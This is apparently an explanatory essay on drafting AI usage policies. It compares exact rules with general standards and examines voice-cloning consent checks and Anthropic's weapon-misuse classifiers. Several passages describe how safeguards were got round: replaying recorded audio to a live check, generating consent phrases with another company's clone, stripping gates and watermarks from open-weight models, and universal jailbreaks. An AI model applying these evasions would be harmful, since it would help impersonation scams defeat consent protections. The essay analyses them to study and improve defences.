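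The example also ignores the harmless uses that the rule forbids and the effort users put into interpreting either text. It treats the escape rate as constant, although people who read an exact rule can plan around it. Finally, it assigns the same loss to every escape, but a single use might do so much damage that a detailed rule is worth having even if it applies only once a decade. That may be why Anthropic has written so much about machinery that could crush someone, though presumably few of its users operate such machinery.

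### Over- and under-inclusion

Rules misfire because they use an easily checked fact in place of what the drafter cares about. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, gives the example of a restaurant sign that reads "No dogs allowed". The owner presumably wants to keep out animals that annoy the customers. The sign is over-inclusive because it excludes a well-behaved guide dog, and under-inclusive because it does not exclude a bear.

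A manager who decides each case on its merits will admit the guide dog and turn away the bear, treating the sign as only a rule of thumb. In Schauer's account, the sign becomes a genuine rule when the manager treats its wording as a reason to act even where the result does not serve the sign's purpose. Schauer calls this entrenchment. A manager taking an intermediate approach does whatever is best overall but counts the value of having a rule, such as customers being able to rely on the sign.

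Rules allocate power, which is one reason to accept some of the bad results they produce. A police officer enforcing a limit of 55 miles per hour decides only how fast a car was going, while one told to "ensure safe driving" also decides what safe driving is. A developer with many reviewers, some of them perhaps working for contractors, may prefer to decide for itself what counts as acceptable use.

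A simple voice rule might prohibit using a recording of a person to copy that person's voice without their express consent. The rule is meant to keep people from being misrepresented or exploited. It is over-inclusive if it stops a museum from letting visitors hear the recreated voice of a singer who died a century ago and cannot consent. It is under-inclusive if a user creates a voice from a written description and adjusts the description until the result sounds like a living actor. The rule does not apply because no recording was used, but the actor suffers the same harm.

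A similar gap appeared long before voice models. In the 1980s an advertising agency working for Ford hired one of Bette Midler's former backing singers to imitate her in a car commercial. A California statute protected people against unauthorised commercial use of their voice, but in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988) the Ninth Circuit held that it did not apply because the voice in the commercial was not Midler's. She could still sue under the state's common law, the more general principles that judges develop from case to case. Under those principles, the court held, sellers may not deliberately imitate a famous singer's distinctive voice to advertise a product.

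Schauer notes that the two kinds of error may call for different treatment. Admitting the guide dog seems to take less authority than excluding the bear, because excluding the bear means enforcing a ban that nobody announced. The same is true of usage policies. Few people would object if a developer let the museum go ahead. But if it closed the account of someone who had used only a written description, that person could reasonably reply that the rule mentioned recordings. OpenAI could act anyway, because it reserves the right to withhold access, and its actual rule for Prompt-to-Voice avoids the problem by forbidding users to reproduce a voice by any method. This broader wording is still fairly exact, since a reviewer still asks about resemblance and consent.

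### Open texture

Everyone can agree that there was no recording in the case of the written description. In other cases, people may not know whether the word applies. Suppose a service deletes the original audio but keeps a numerical profile of the voice. The drafter may never have thought about whether the profile is a recording, and a dictionary will not settle the question.

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in 1945 for the possibility that even an apparently precise word will meet a case its users did not foresee. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart starts from the premise that officials cannot give every person separate instructions, so they have to refer to classes of people, acts and things, and rely on the public to recognise what belongs to each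 class.

Hart's best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly applies to a car, but it is uncertain whether it applies to a child's electric toy car, partly because the drafters' intentions may not provide an answer. Until toy cars appeared, nobody had to decide how much quiet in the park to give up for the children who would enjoy them. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts the reply by another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller, who denied that the words of a rule could ever settle a case by themselves. Fuller imagined a group that wants to put a working military truck on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the ban should apply.

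Fuller's truck shows that a clear word can give a doubtful result, but clear words are still useful. Most drivers who approach the park know what the sign means, and most people who upload a stranger's speech to a cloning tool would know what "recording" means.

Open texture can also be useful. Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, reads Hart as treating it as an advantage because officials can decide an unforeseen case once they know its facts, though they must be willing to use that freedom. Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, argues against Hart that law does not necessarily have an open texture beyond that of the language in which its rules are written. If this is right, officials can choose whether to set their rules aside in unforeseen cases. Developers can make the same choice by saying in the policy whether reviewers may make exceptions, as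 Google does for artistic and educational work.

### Technology-specific and technology-neutral law

Since technology produces many of these surprises, lawmakers may try to write rules that don't mention specific technologies. The definition of a copy in the US Copyright Act of 1976 covers any method "now known or later developed". In 1988 Congress was more specific when it protected the privacy of people who rented "prerecorded video cassette tapes or similar audio visual materials". Cassettes fell out of use, but in 2012 a federal court in California allowed a claim against the streaming service Hulu to proceed under the same law because it included the words "or similar".

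*Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (Easterbrook, 1996) makes the classic argument for general law. Easterbrook, a US appeals court judge, compared the law of cyberspace with an imaginary course on the law of the horse. Such a course would collect cases about people who buy horses, race them or get kicked by them, and it would teach students less than studying contracts and torts. For the internet, he advised lawyers to "develop a sound law of intellectual property, then apply it to computer networks". He also argued for general law on the grounds that lawyers tend to be wrong about where technology is going, and that courts had not yet even settled how much of a journal a researcher could photocopy.

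In the same article, Easterbrook also calls for clearer rules, for better-defined property rights so that people can bargain over them, and for initial choices that are easy to reverse if they turn out badly. His argument supports rules that are general in scope and exact in wording. Someone who cites it in favour of a policy that merely forbids "harm" overlooks the need for exact wording.

Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, replied that there was something general to learn from the internet. Behaviour is constrained by four things: law, social norms, prices, and what Lessig calls architecture, which online means the code of hardware and software. The same legal rule can therefore have very different effects in different places. A shopkeeper who may not sell pornography to children can usually see that a customer is a child, but a website operator in the 1990s could not. A rule can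 thus stop working even when lawmakers leave it unchanged. Similarly, a familiar voice on the telephone used to be decent evidence of who was calling, and voice cloning has weakened that protection against fraud without requiring any change in the law.

Later writers have defended specialised law on other grounds. *The Horse Manifesto* (2015), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, argues that empirical work requires scholars to study the facts of a particular field in depth. Paul Ohm, writing about surveillance in 2010, saw an advantage in specific laws going out of date, because Congress then has to examine the question again when the technology changes, and the police do not simply carry old powers over to new devices.

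Developers are in a better position than Easterbrook's judges because they know their own products, can see some of what users do with them, and can amend a policy within months. Easterbrook's warning about prediction is therefore less serious for a rule on an existing feature, though it still applies to what people will eventually do with that feature.

### Rules for models and rules for uses

People disagree in a similar way about public regulation of AI. Some want rules to apply to the use of AI, and others want additional rules for the most capable models, whatever people use them for.

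Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, took the first position in 2024 when opposing SB 1047, a California bill on large models. Ng compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and argued that it makes little sense to hold the motor's manufacturer responsible for the bomb. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also argued for regulating applications and leaving research and development alone. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a more technical reason. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to determine whether the email is for marketing or phishing, because that depends on facts outside the conversation.

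Anderljung and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that rules about use come too late for some dangers. New capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers find it hard to prevent misuse once a model is available, and copies can spread beyond anyone's control. They proposed safety standards for developers to meet before and after release. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, supported SB 1047, which would have required safety plans for models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million.

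That threshold is an exact rule with the usual weaknesses of under- and over-inclusion. Governor Gavin Newsom raised both when he vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and that the bill took no account of whether people used a model in a high-risk setting. A year later he signed a lighter law that again used 10²⁶ operations to identify the models it covered. The European Union's AI Act regulates both high-risk uses and general-purpose models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but it lets the European Commission designate models below that figure, so officials can correct some of the threshold's errors.

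The two positions are compatible for many purposes. Narayanan and Kapoor are convincing about emails, where the harm depends on who receives the email and what the lie is. Their argument is weaker for a capability that is dangerous in almost anyone's hands. A developer also controls the model itself, so it can combine a usage policy that bans fraud with limits on which voices the model will produce.

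### Whether general rules anticipate more

In theory, a general rule protects better than a detailed one against misuse that nobody has listed. SpaceXSI's requirement "to be a good human" could cover almost any bad act, including ones nobody has invented yet. But most general rules in usage policies name a harm, so the only new misuse they cover is new ways of causing that harm.

A ban on fraud covers scams by any new means, but it doesn't cover an openly labelled copy of an actor's voice. A rule requiring consent for voice cloning does, even if its drafter was thinking only of bail scams. General rules that ban a harm therefore cover new ways of causing it, and capability-specific rules can cover new harms from a familiar capability. Neither kind of rule covers a new harm from a new capability, so a developer needs a catch-all clause or an amendment for that.

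Wide coverage also has drawbacks. The people who phoned McCaw did not need a policy to know that their conduct was wrong. The users who need notice of what is allowed are mostly honest ones near the boundary, such as the psychologist whose participants must not know that they are talking to a machine. A standard leaves them guessing, and those who care most about following the rules are likely to give up more permitted uses than others do.

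Enforcers have a related problem, because they cannot tell from a ban on fraud what to look for. Somebody has to decide, for example, that an invented accident, a demand for secrecy and a courier together justify a closer look. Developers can write this down as internal guidance, which is then a detailed rule that users cannot read.

Courts reduce this difficulty over time. When a judge explains in a published decision why a certain speed was excessive, later drivers have something closer to a rule. Developers seldom publish decisions about individual users, so their standards may become clear to staff but remain vague to everyone else. Published examples help, such as those in Anthropic's article on agents, which give users notice without narrowing the general rules.

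### Private contracts and software

Kaplow compares the total costs to society, but a developer mainly bears its own. In the break-even example, suppose that the losses from escaped cases fall on people like McCaw. Writing the rule then breaks even for the developer at 30 cases, but for society at 90. At 60 cases, the developer would save 90 units by writing the rule, while society as a whole would be 30 units worse off. Bad publicity and the threat of lawsuits reduce this difference, but probably do not remove it.

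Easterbrook argued that contract terms in general are part of the product, like the size of a computer's disk, and that companies have as much reason to offer good terms as good disks because customers will pay for them. This works tolerably well for a customer who wants clear rules on research, but it doesn't help someone whose brother's voice a stranger has copied, since that person never chose or paid for the product.

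Software also changes the costs. If an automated system can apply either the rule or the standard for 0.1 units per case, the rule saves nothing on application, so no number of cases will recover the 90 extra units spent on drafting it. The argument for the rule then depends on it producing fewer mistakes and giving better notice. That argument may still be strong, because a system that applies a vague word at little cost can still misapply it millions of times.

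Kaplow's distinction between content fixed before the conduct and content fixed after it also becomes less clear. A developer can set a classifier's threshold in advance, like a speed limit, but keep it secret. The user then faces a rigid rule with no more warning than a standard would give. The introduction to *The Law of the Horse* lists transparency among the general lessons of cyberspace because online systems make it easy to regulate people without their noticing.

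Legal rules mostly leave people free to break them and face the consequences. Code, as Lessig points out, can make the act impossible. This prevents some harm, but it also leaves no one to make an exception, as a person might have done for the guide dog. If a voice service blocks every request for which it has no consent on file, the museum can ask for an exception only if someone has built a way to do so.

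Such control depends on who runs the code. Lessig (1999) argued in *The Limits in Open Code* that open-source software weakens a government's ability to regulate behaviour through code. Developers that release model weights face much the same limit, because users can remove a check that runs on their own machines. That leaves developers with only a contract, which Klyman noted they often cannot enforce against individual users.

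## Voice cloning rules, from consent to output

Developers can enforce a rule against copying voices when a customer asks for access, when the speaker gives consent, while the model is generating speech, or after the audio has left the service. OpenAI has used different combinations of these checks since it built its first voice-cloning model in late 2022.

### Voice Engine and its trusted partners

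OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) introduced Voice Engine to the public, a model that could read any text aloud in a voice closely resembling the speaker on a single 15-second recording. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that the model doesn't need separate training for each speaker. It starts with random noise and removes the noise in steps until the audio matches how the speaker would probably say the text. A short video on social media may therefore be enough to copy a stranger's voice.

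OpenAI at first used Voice Engine only for preset voices based on recordings by professional actors. In late 2023 it began letting a small group of trusted partners create custom voices. These partners had to obtain explicit and informed consent from every speaker and tell listeners that the voices were AI-generated. OpenAI barred them from building tools that let individual users create their own voices. It also monitored the partners' use and added a watermark, a signal in the audio that let it trace where a recording came from.

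Consent and disclosure depended on the partners keeping their word. OpenAI had chosen the partners, so trusting them was reasonable, and it left room for unusual cases. Doctors at Lifespan, an American health system, used audio from a school project video to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. She might have failed an automated check that required her to read a statement aloud.

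OpenAI wanted any broad release to have two further safeguards: a way to verify that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice, and a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people. Such a list suits cases like the 2024 robocalls that used a clone of Joe Biden's voice, but it would not have helped Angie McCaw, because her brother would not have been on it.

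### GPT-4o and its preset voices

GPT-4o takes in and produces sound with a single neural network, so it can pick up a voice from the conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that in rare cases during testing, the model unintentionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice. No usage rule could have prevented this, because the user had not asked for a copy.

OpenAI restricted GPT-4o to preset voices. To enforce this, it trained the model on examples that used the chosen voice and built a separate classifier that compares the output with that voice while the model is speaking. If the two do not match, the system blocks the output.

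OpenAI's list of permitted preset voices excludes everyone who is not on it, including people OpenAI has never heard of, whereas a list of forbidden voices would cover only the people OpenAI had thought to add. The preset list is also easier to apply, since the classifier only has to recognise a few known voices. However, it means nobody can use the model to speak in their own voice, even for a good reason.

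In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every "meaningful" departure from the chosen voice, both in English and in other languages (recall of 1.0). About one alarm in 25 was false in English (precision of 0.96) and about one in 20 in other languages (0.95). The test material included other preset voices, clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and various human voices.

These figures do not show how many users lost a harmless conversation, because precision depends on how common departures were in the test. The classifier wrongly flagged about 4% of normal English conversations if half of the English test conversations contained a departure, but only about 0.04% if one in a hundred did. OpenAI acknowledged that its system disconnected more non-English conversations than necessary, which it described as a quality and usability problem. Accepting some false alarms made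 sense here because a disconnected user can usually start again.

OpenAI also trained GPT-4o to refuse when a user plays a recording of someone and asks who it is, unless the content of the recording gives the answer. If a stranger recites "four score and seven years ago", the model should name Abraham Lincoln as the source of the words, but it should not name a celebrity who reads out a random sentence. When it should have refused, an early version correctly refused 83% of the time, and the released version 98%. When it should have answered, accuracy rose from 70% to 83%.

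In an outside test, the refusals were less consistent. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) tested the model on two versions of what it treats as the same task, speaker verification (deciding whether recordings come from the same person). GPT-4o tended to refuse one version and answer the other. A refusal learned from examples may depend on how the request is made. The classifier for preset voices avoids this weakness because it checks only the output audio.

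### Custom voices from a recording

By late 2026 OpenAI allowed some business customers to do what it had ruled out for GPT-4o. OpenAI sets out the following procedure for creating a voice from a recording:

1. The customer asks OpenAI's sales team for access, which only eligible organisations receive.
2. The speaker records a fixed phrase, stating that they own the voice and consent to OpenAI using it "to create a synthetic voice model". OpenAI provides the phrase in 16 languages, and any departure from the script makes the request fail.
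3. The customer uploads the consent recording and a separate sample of the voice, which can last up to 60 seconds.
4. OpenAI rejects the request if the two recordings have different speakers.
5. If they match, the customer receives an identifier for the new voice and can use it in an application. Each organisation can create up to 20 voices from recordings.

A scammer who found a clip of Mike on social media would fail this procedure, because Mike never recorded the phrase and a recording in the scammer's own voice would not match the clip.

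The procedure uses software to check whether a recording contains certain words and whether two recordings sound like the same person, in place of the harder question of whether the person agreed. Both checks can pass without real consent. An employee might read the phrase because a manager insisted, or a fraudster might clone a voice with another company's tool and have the clone read the phrase. Customers upload the consent recording as a file, so OpenAI does not watch the speaker record it, and much of the protection against forgeries probably comes from the restriction to eligible customers.

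OpenAI also allows customers to reuse one consent recording if the same actor makes several attempts at a voice. The actor does not have to repeat the phrase after every poor take, but this also means a customer can create a new voice without the actor consenting again.

### Voices from a written description

OpenAI's other route to a custom voice, Prompt-to-Voice, requires neither a reference recording nor a consent recording. The customer describes the voice in writing, for example as "a calm, reassuring adult voice", and can specify qualities such as accent, pitch, hoarseness and pace. All customers of OpenAI's programming interface can use the feature, and each organisation can save up to 100 voices. It works only with GPT-Live, the family of conversational voice models that OpenAI introduced in July 2026.

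The difference is sensible because most voice descriptions refer to no one in particular, so the customer has nobody's consent to record. OpenAI instead tells customers not to request imitations of named people, public figures or fictional characters, and not to create children's voices. The contract also requires express consent for any reproduction of a real voice.

A user could still adjust a description until the voice resembles a living actor's. OpenAI's advice to change one quality at a time and compare the results on the same short passage would make this easier. OpenAI keeps the description with the saved voice, which could help a reviewer if the description names the actor. A description that mentions only a low, hoarse voice and a Texan accent would help much less.

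How much this matters depends on how closely the voice must resemble the real one. A list of qualities is unlikely to reproduce an ordinary person's voice well enough to fool their sister in a long conversation. But the man who phoned McCaw described a broken nose, which would have helped explain why his voice sounded slightly different. A famous voice might be easier to suggest, because listeners already associate certain mannerisms with it.

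The contract thus covers both routes, but only the recording route has a technical check for consent. For Prompt-to-Voice, the consent rule depends on honest customers, complaints and what OpenAI's monitoring catches.

### Testing and watermarking GPT-Live

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 8, 2026) describes tests in which internal and external red teamers, people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, looked for weaknesses in the model's safety training. They tested the model without the additional protections used in the finished product. The subjects included impersonation, speaker identification, scams and manipulation, and voices that sound like children's.

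According to OpenAI, early rounds of testing found voice cloning and impersonation to be "policy-compliant by default", and the company focused its further work on problems such as sexual content and emotional reliance. OpenAI gave rates for GPT-4o's classifier but none for this finding. The finding applies to the product as first launched. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes a set of predefined voices in ChatGPT and says that outside developers would get access later. Those developers can now use custom voices with GPT-Live, so testers would have to repeat the work with such voices to learn whether the finding still holds.

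In the finished product, OpenAI checks what users and the model say during the conversation. If the system detects something potentially unsafe, it can steer or interrupt the answer, play a spoken safety message, or, in higher-risk cases, end the conversation. These checks can apply to any voice, including one the speaker freely agreed to provide.

On July 31 OpenAI added watermarks to supported audio from GPT-Live, both in ChatGPT and for outside developers. The watermarks use Google DeepMind's SynthID technology. OpenAI also offers a public tool that checks supported audio files for its signals, and other companies can build the same check into their own systems.

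Such a watermark helps establish where a recording came from, but not whether the speaker consented or the words are true, since a bank's honest helpline and a scam can carry the same mark. It is also little use during an ordinary phone call unless the phone or the network checks for it. McCaw would have needed a recording of the call to test, and she had no reason to test one until she had paid twice.

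Careful listening does not reliably detect synthetic speech. In *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026), two forensic voice examiners tried to distinguish genuine sentences from synthetic ones. They detected 68 of 72 wholly synthetic English sentences from YourTTS, a model released in 2022, but only 47 of 72 from ElevenLabs' 2024 system. When only part of a recording was synthetic, they detected 7 of 18 English sentences from ElevenLabs. They also misjudged some genuine sentences, correctly accepting only 21 of 32 in Czech. Two examiners are too few to estimate precisely how well the profession does, but most people who receive a scam call have less training and less time to think.

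### Consent checks at other companies

Microsoft restricts who may clone a voice and what they may use it for. According to a reply on its support forum (Microsoft, 2026), only customers who work directly with its account teams are eligible for custom neural voice, its service for building synthetic versions of real voices. They must register and may use the voice only for purposes Microsoft has approved. Microsoft's *Equip voice agents with custom voice* (2026) also includes approval and consent requirements for companies that want such a voice in their call centres.

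Google Cloud restricts access to voice cloning, and its *Voice cloning* directs customers to request access. *Chirp 3* describes how they submit up to 10 seconds of reference speech and a consent recording, which must use Google's script. Google then returns a "voice cloning key", a text string that represents the voice. The customer stores this key, and several devices can use it at the same time.

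ElevenLabs' *Safety* lists checks on new customers, a block on cloning celebrities and other high-risk voices, and "technological verification" for its Professional Voice Cloning tool. ElevenLabs calls this verification voiceCAPTCHA and has described it as a way to ensure that users of the high-fidelity tool can clone only their own voice. That is stricter than requiring consent, because a user who has a friend's permission still cannot clone the friend's voice. However, the company does not require this verification for every kind of cloning it offers.

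Grok's developer, SpaceXSI, offers voice cloning under its earlier name, xAI. *Custom Voices* describes a check in which the user reads a phrase aloud, software confirms the words in real time, and a second comparison confirms that the same person made the full recording. The company says this makes it impossible to clone another person's voice or to make a clone from an existing recording.

| Service | Who can clone a voice | Proof of consent |
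|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from a recording | Eligible customers | Fixed phrase that must match the sample |
| Microsoft custom neural voice | Customers with an account team, for approved purposes | Spoken statement that must match the training recordings |
| Google Cloud instant custom voice | Customers with special access | Fixed phrase, submitted with the sample |
| ElevenLabs Professional Voice Cloning | Customers who pass checks at sign-up | Verification that the voice is the user's own |
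| xAI Custom Voices | Users in the United States, except Illinois | Phrase read live that must match the recording |

The exception for Illinois presumably reflects the state's strict law on biometric data. Enterprise customers also seem able to create voices through the API without submitting a spoken phrase. xAI's technical documentation for the feature requires only an audio file and lists no field for a phrase. The company may check these customers by contract or in some other way, but the documented procedure does not match its statement that every custom voice goes through both stages.

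The words that companies ask speakers to read aloud differ in how clearly they record consent. OpenAI and Google use almost the same sentence, in which the speaker agrees that the company may create a synthetic voice model. Microsoft requires speakers to give their own name and the name of the business that will "create and use" the synthetic version, so the recording is evidence of who received permission. xAI's example phrase is "My voice is my key". Reading it aloud shows that a person is present, but someone who heard only that phrase would not know they were agreeing to a clone.

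Requiring spoken consent can exclude people who can no longer speak. Lifespan's patient had a usable recording from before her illness, but she might not have been able to read OpenAI's consent phrase in a matching voice. xAI advertises custom voices for people who have lost the ability to speak, yet its ban on existing recordings seems to exclude anyone who did not make a clone before losing their speech. The museum that wants to recreate a dead singer's voice has the same problem. A developer could let a doctor or an heir vouch for the speaker, but staff would then have to examine documents.

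### Consumer Reports' test and what followed

In March 2025 the American non-profit Consumer Reports published a test of voice cloning products from six companies. Its report, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, concluded that four of the companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. The researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio (IT Brew, *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse*, 2025) that was publicly accessible (Axios, *AI voice-cloning scams*, 2025).

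ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked the researchers only to tick a box confirming that they had the right to clone the voice, or to make a similar declaration. Resemble AI required a real-time recording, but NBC Miami reports that the researchers got around this by playing existing audio from a computer. Descript required a specific spoken statement, which NBC Miami describes as the only somewhat effective safeguard of the six. A user could still get around it by generating the statement with a voice clone from another service.

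Someone who has already made a good clone elsewhere has little reason to go to that trouble. A strict company can keep scammers away from its own product, but the people they call are hardly safer while scammers can use an equally convincing product that only asks them to tick a box confirming consent. Price was not much of an obstacle either, since ElevenLabs charged $5 for a custom clone, Resemble AI charged $1, and the other four were free. According to Claburn, who covered the test for The Register, four of the six companies required only a name and an email address to open an account.

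The test used one employee's voice on six products and showed convincingly whether each company had a consent check. It could not show how often fraudsters succeed or what happens after they make a clone. ElevenLabs' reply covered those later stages as well as cloning itself. Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me* reports that the company listed customer screening, voiceCAPTCHA, a block on the voices of hundreds of public figures, and signed data in its audio files that records their origin. The reply answers the charge that ElevenLabs had no safeguards, but not the finding that a researcher could clone a private person's voice by ticking a box.

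US Senator Maggie Hassan put more specific questions to ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED in April 2026. The Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026) cites an FBI figure of $893 million in losses to AI-related scams in 2025, a total not limited to cloned voices. Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026) reports that Hassan asked how the companies verify consent and how many users they had flagged. She also asked what share of those users they had detected before the tool generated a voice without consent, and what share only afterwards.

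Those figures would show how much a company relies on prevention and how much on catching people later. ElevenLabs told Axios that it had "a comprehensive set of safeguards", including blocks on celebrity voices and both automated and human review. The other three companies did not immediately respond.

Speechify's *Instant voice cloning* describes an earlier rule that required customers to supply the speaker's full name and email address as a record of consent. In July, the company began reviewing cloned voices by hand before customers could use them with its newer model, according to its *cloned voices on simba-3.2 (manual approval)*. Customers could still use cloned voices without approval on its older models, which imitated speakers less well.

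On July 27 the Consumer Federation of America (2026) published a complaint accusing Speechify of facilitating impersonation scams. The group argued that users could open accounts under false identities and that letting them certify consent themselves offered no meaningful protection.

In September Speechify replaced the declaration with a spoken check, described in its *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*. The speaker reads a single-use phrase that expires quickly. The company checks the words and rejects the request if the speaker is not the person whose voice the customer wants to clone. Such a phrase is harder to prepare for in advance than a fixed one, although a fraudster with another cloning tool could still generate the speech on the spot.

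Speechify switched off the old method for all customers on September 23. It usually gives customers 12 months to adapt to such changes, but it allowed much less time for this one because it considered cloning without a consent check "a safety liability". The company did not say whether the letters or the complaint had influenced its decision. Existing clones still work, so someone who made a false declaration to clone a relative's voice in August can keep using the clone.

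The Speechify result in Consumer Reports' test is therefore out of date, but ticked boxes are still in use. *Alania-2* (2026), which describes a Turkish speech system, acknowledges that the user's statement is the only safeguard against misuse of the system's instant clones. Its professional clones require a live reading and a speaker match. The developers had not yet added a watermark, and they had no rule on public figures beyond the general consent requirement.

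### Consent to a clone and consent to its uses

Suppose an actor agrees to become the voice of a bank's helpline and reads OpenAI's consent phrase. A year later the bank uses the same voice to chase customers for overdue payments, a use the actor might well have refused. OpenAI's check would not stop the bank, because the consent recording is genuine and the speaker matches, and neither would a ban on fraud, because the calls are truthful.

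The phrase covers creating a model and mentions no purpose. The actor would have to rely on a contract with the bank, and OpenAI's software does not examine that contract. A Google customer can use a key from an English recording to generate German or French, so the voice can say things the speaker could not have said. Microsoft comes closest to dealing with the problem because it approves particular uses. But the approval is an agreement between Microsoft and the bank, so it helps the actor only if Microsoft would object to the same things the actor would.

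Researchers who work with recorded speech also face the question of consent. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026) used recordings available under licences or research conditions to generate new speech in the speakers' voices. The paper acknowledges that permission to use a recording is not necessarily consent to create new utterances, and that the researchers did not ask the speakers. They therefore share the synthetic audio only for approved, non-commercial research, under an agreement that forbids impersonation and commercial copying of the voices.

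Asking a speaker to approve every sentence would make a helpline impossible to run. A more practical rule would require the spoken consent to name the customer and the kind of use, and would let the speaker withdraw it. OpenAI can already revoke a voice, since its instructions cover requests that fail for that reason. With Google's system, a speaker who withdraws consent would probably need the customer's cooperation, because the customer holds the key. ElevenLabs has a form for reporting voices used without consent, but people first have to find out that someone is using their voice.

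### Fraud with a stock voice

Consent checks would not have stopped the supposed lawyer who asked McCaw for bail money, since the callers could have used a preset voice made with the actor's consent. Enforcing the ban on fraud in such a case means examining what the voice says. Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny* reports that Consumer Reports wants companies to flag and prohibit audio containing phrases common in scams. ElevenLabs has described automated systems that scan content and either block it or send it to human moderators. These measures apply regardless of whose voice is used, so they can cover both the lawyer and the brother.

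They can also block harmless fiction, and a scammer can evade them by generating "I've had an accident" and "The courier will be there at four" as separate clips, neither of which looks suspicious alone. A service that conducts the whole conversation, as GPT-Live does, has more evidence because it also processes the victim's questions and the request for money. Even that evidence may not show whether the man on the phone is a lawyer.

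### Voice models without a gate

All of these checks run on a company's servers. In *Voice Cloning with Consent*, Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, proposes a "voice consent gate" for developers who build on such models. The gate unlocks cloning only when the speaker has stated their consent, and honest developers can easily add it to their own products.

However, users can easily remove the gate, as they can other checks that run on their own machines. They can just as easily remove a watermark that a separate program adds after the model has generated the audio. The Alania-2 developers have not released their model's weights, which keeps their checks in place but also prevents others from running the system independently. Once a capable model's weights are public, a stricter consent phrase at OpenAI or Speechify does not stop people from cloning voices with that model.

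Some protection has to come from the organisations and people who receive the calls. When OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, it urged banks to stop using customers' voices to verify their identity for account access. Doing so protects a bank's identity check from cloned voices, whichever model the caller uses.

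## Classifiers built for one kind of misuse

A rule requiring consent to use someone's voice is fairly easy to enforce with software, because a developer can ask for a recording and test it. Most narrow rules can't be checked this way. To tell whether someone is getting help with a chemical weapon, the developer has to judge what the person asks and what the model answers. One way to do this is to train a classifier on that harm alone.

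Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic built classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their main concern was universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards on the great majority of questions in a field. An untrained person trying to make a weapon would need correct, detailed answers at many steps, so a jailbreak that works on only one question would help them much less.

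### Drawing the boundary

Anthropic starts with a written list, which it calls a constitution, of what the classifier should block and allow. In the version for chemical weapons, harmful content includes acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. Harmless content includes listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry.

A usage policy doesn't need to list permitted conduct, because people understand that they may do whatever it doesn't forbid. But a classifier learns from examples, and if all its chemistry examples concerned weapons, it might learn to flag chemistry in general. Sharma and colleagues found that specifying the permitted categories was essential for limiting needless refusals.

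A classifier's boundary can differ from the usage rule it enforces. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has cybersecurity classifiers that distinguish four categories of request. Anthropic gives examples of each and explains how it wants the classifiers to treat them.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by attacking them | Block, for now |
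| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but block a large share |
| Benign use | Fixing a known flaw in code | Allow |

"Dual use" means that attackers and defenders need the same skill. Anthropic's usage policy exempts authorised security research, so a tester who has the owner's permission doesn't break the rules. The classifier still blocks the work, and a conversation seldom proves that the tester has permission. Anthropic expects to keep blocking such requests until it can better limit access to people it trusts, and it already relaxes the safeguards for some verified users.

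Part of this boundary depends on what other models can do, so it moves even if nobody rewrites the rule. Anthropic aims to stop Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find. Once a competitor's model can find them too, Anthropic no longer has a reason to block requests to find them and has to adjust the classifier to let those requests through.

### Examples, scores and thresholds

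Sharma and colleagues generated most of their training examples with language models. A model without refusal training wrote questions for every category on both sides of the list, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filtered out any refusals. The researchers translated and paraphrased the examples so that the classifier would not depend on particular wording. They also added automatically generated jailbreak attempts and harmless material collected from contractors rather than users.

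They used these examples to train two classifiers, one that reads the user's prompt and one that reads the answer as the model writes it. At each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if this score passes a threshold. The system can interrupt a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question, much as OpenAI's voice classifier interrupts GPT-4o, although the user may already have read the beginning.

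The threshold determines how suspicious a conversation must look before the system blocks it. A lower threshold catches more violations but also blocks more harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false positives. The classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to the false positive rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. For single questions, the limit was 5%. The researchers then tried different combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreak attempts within these limits.

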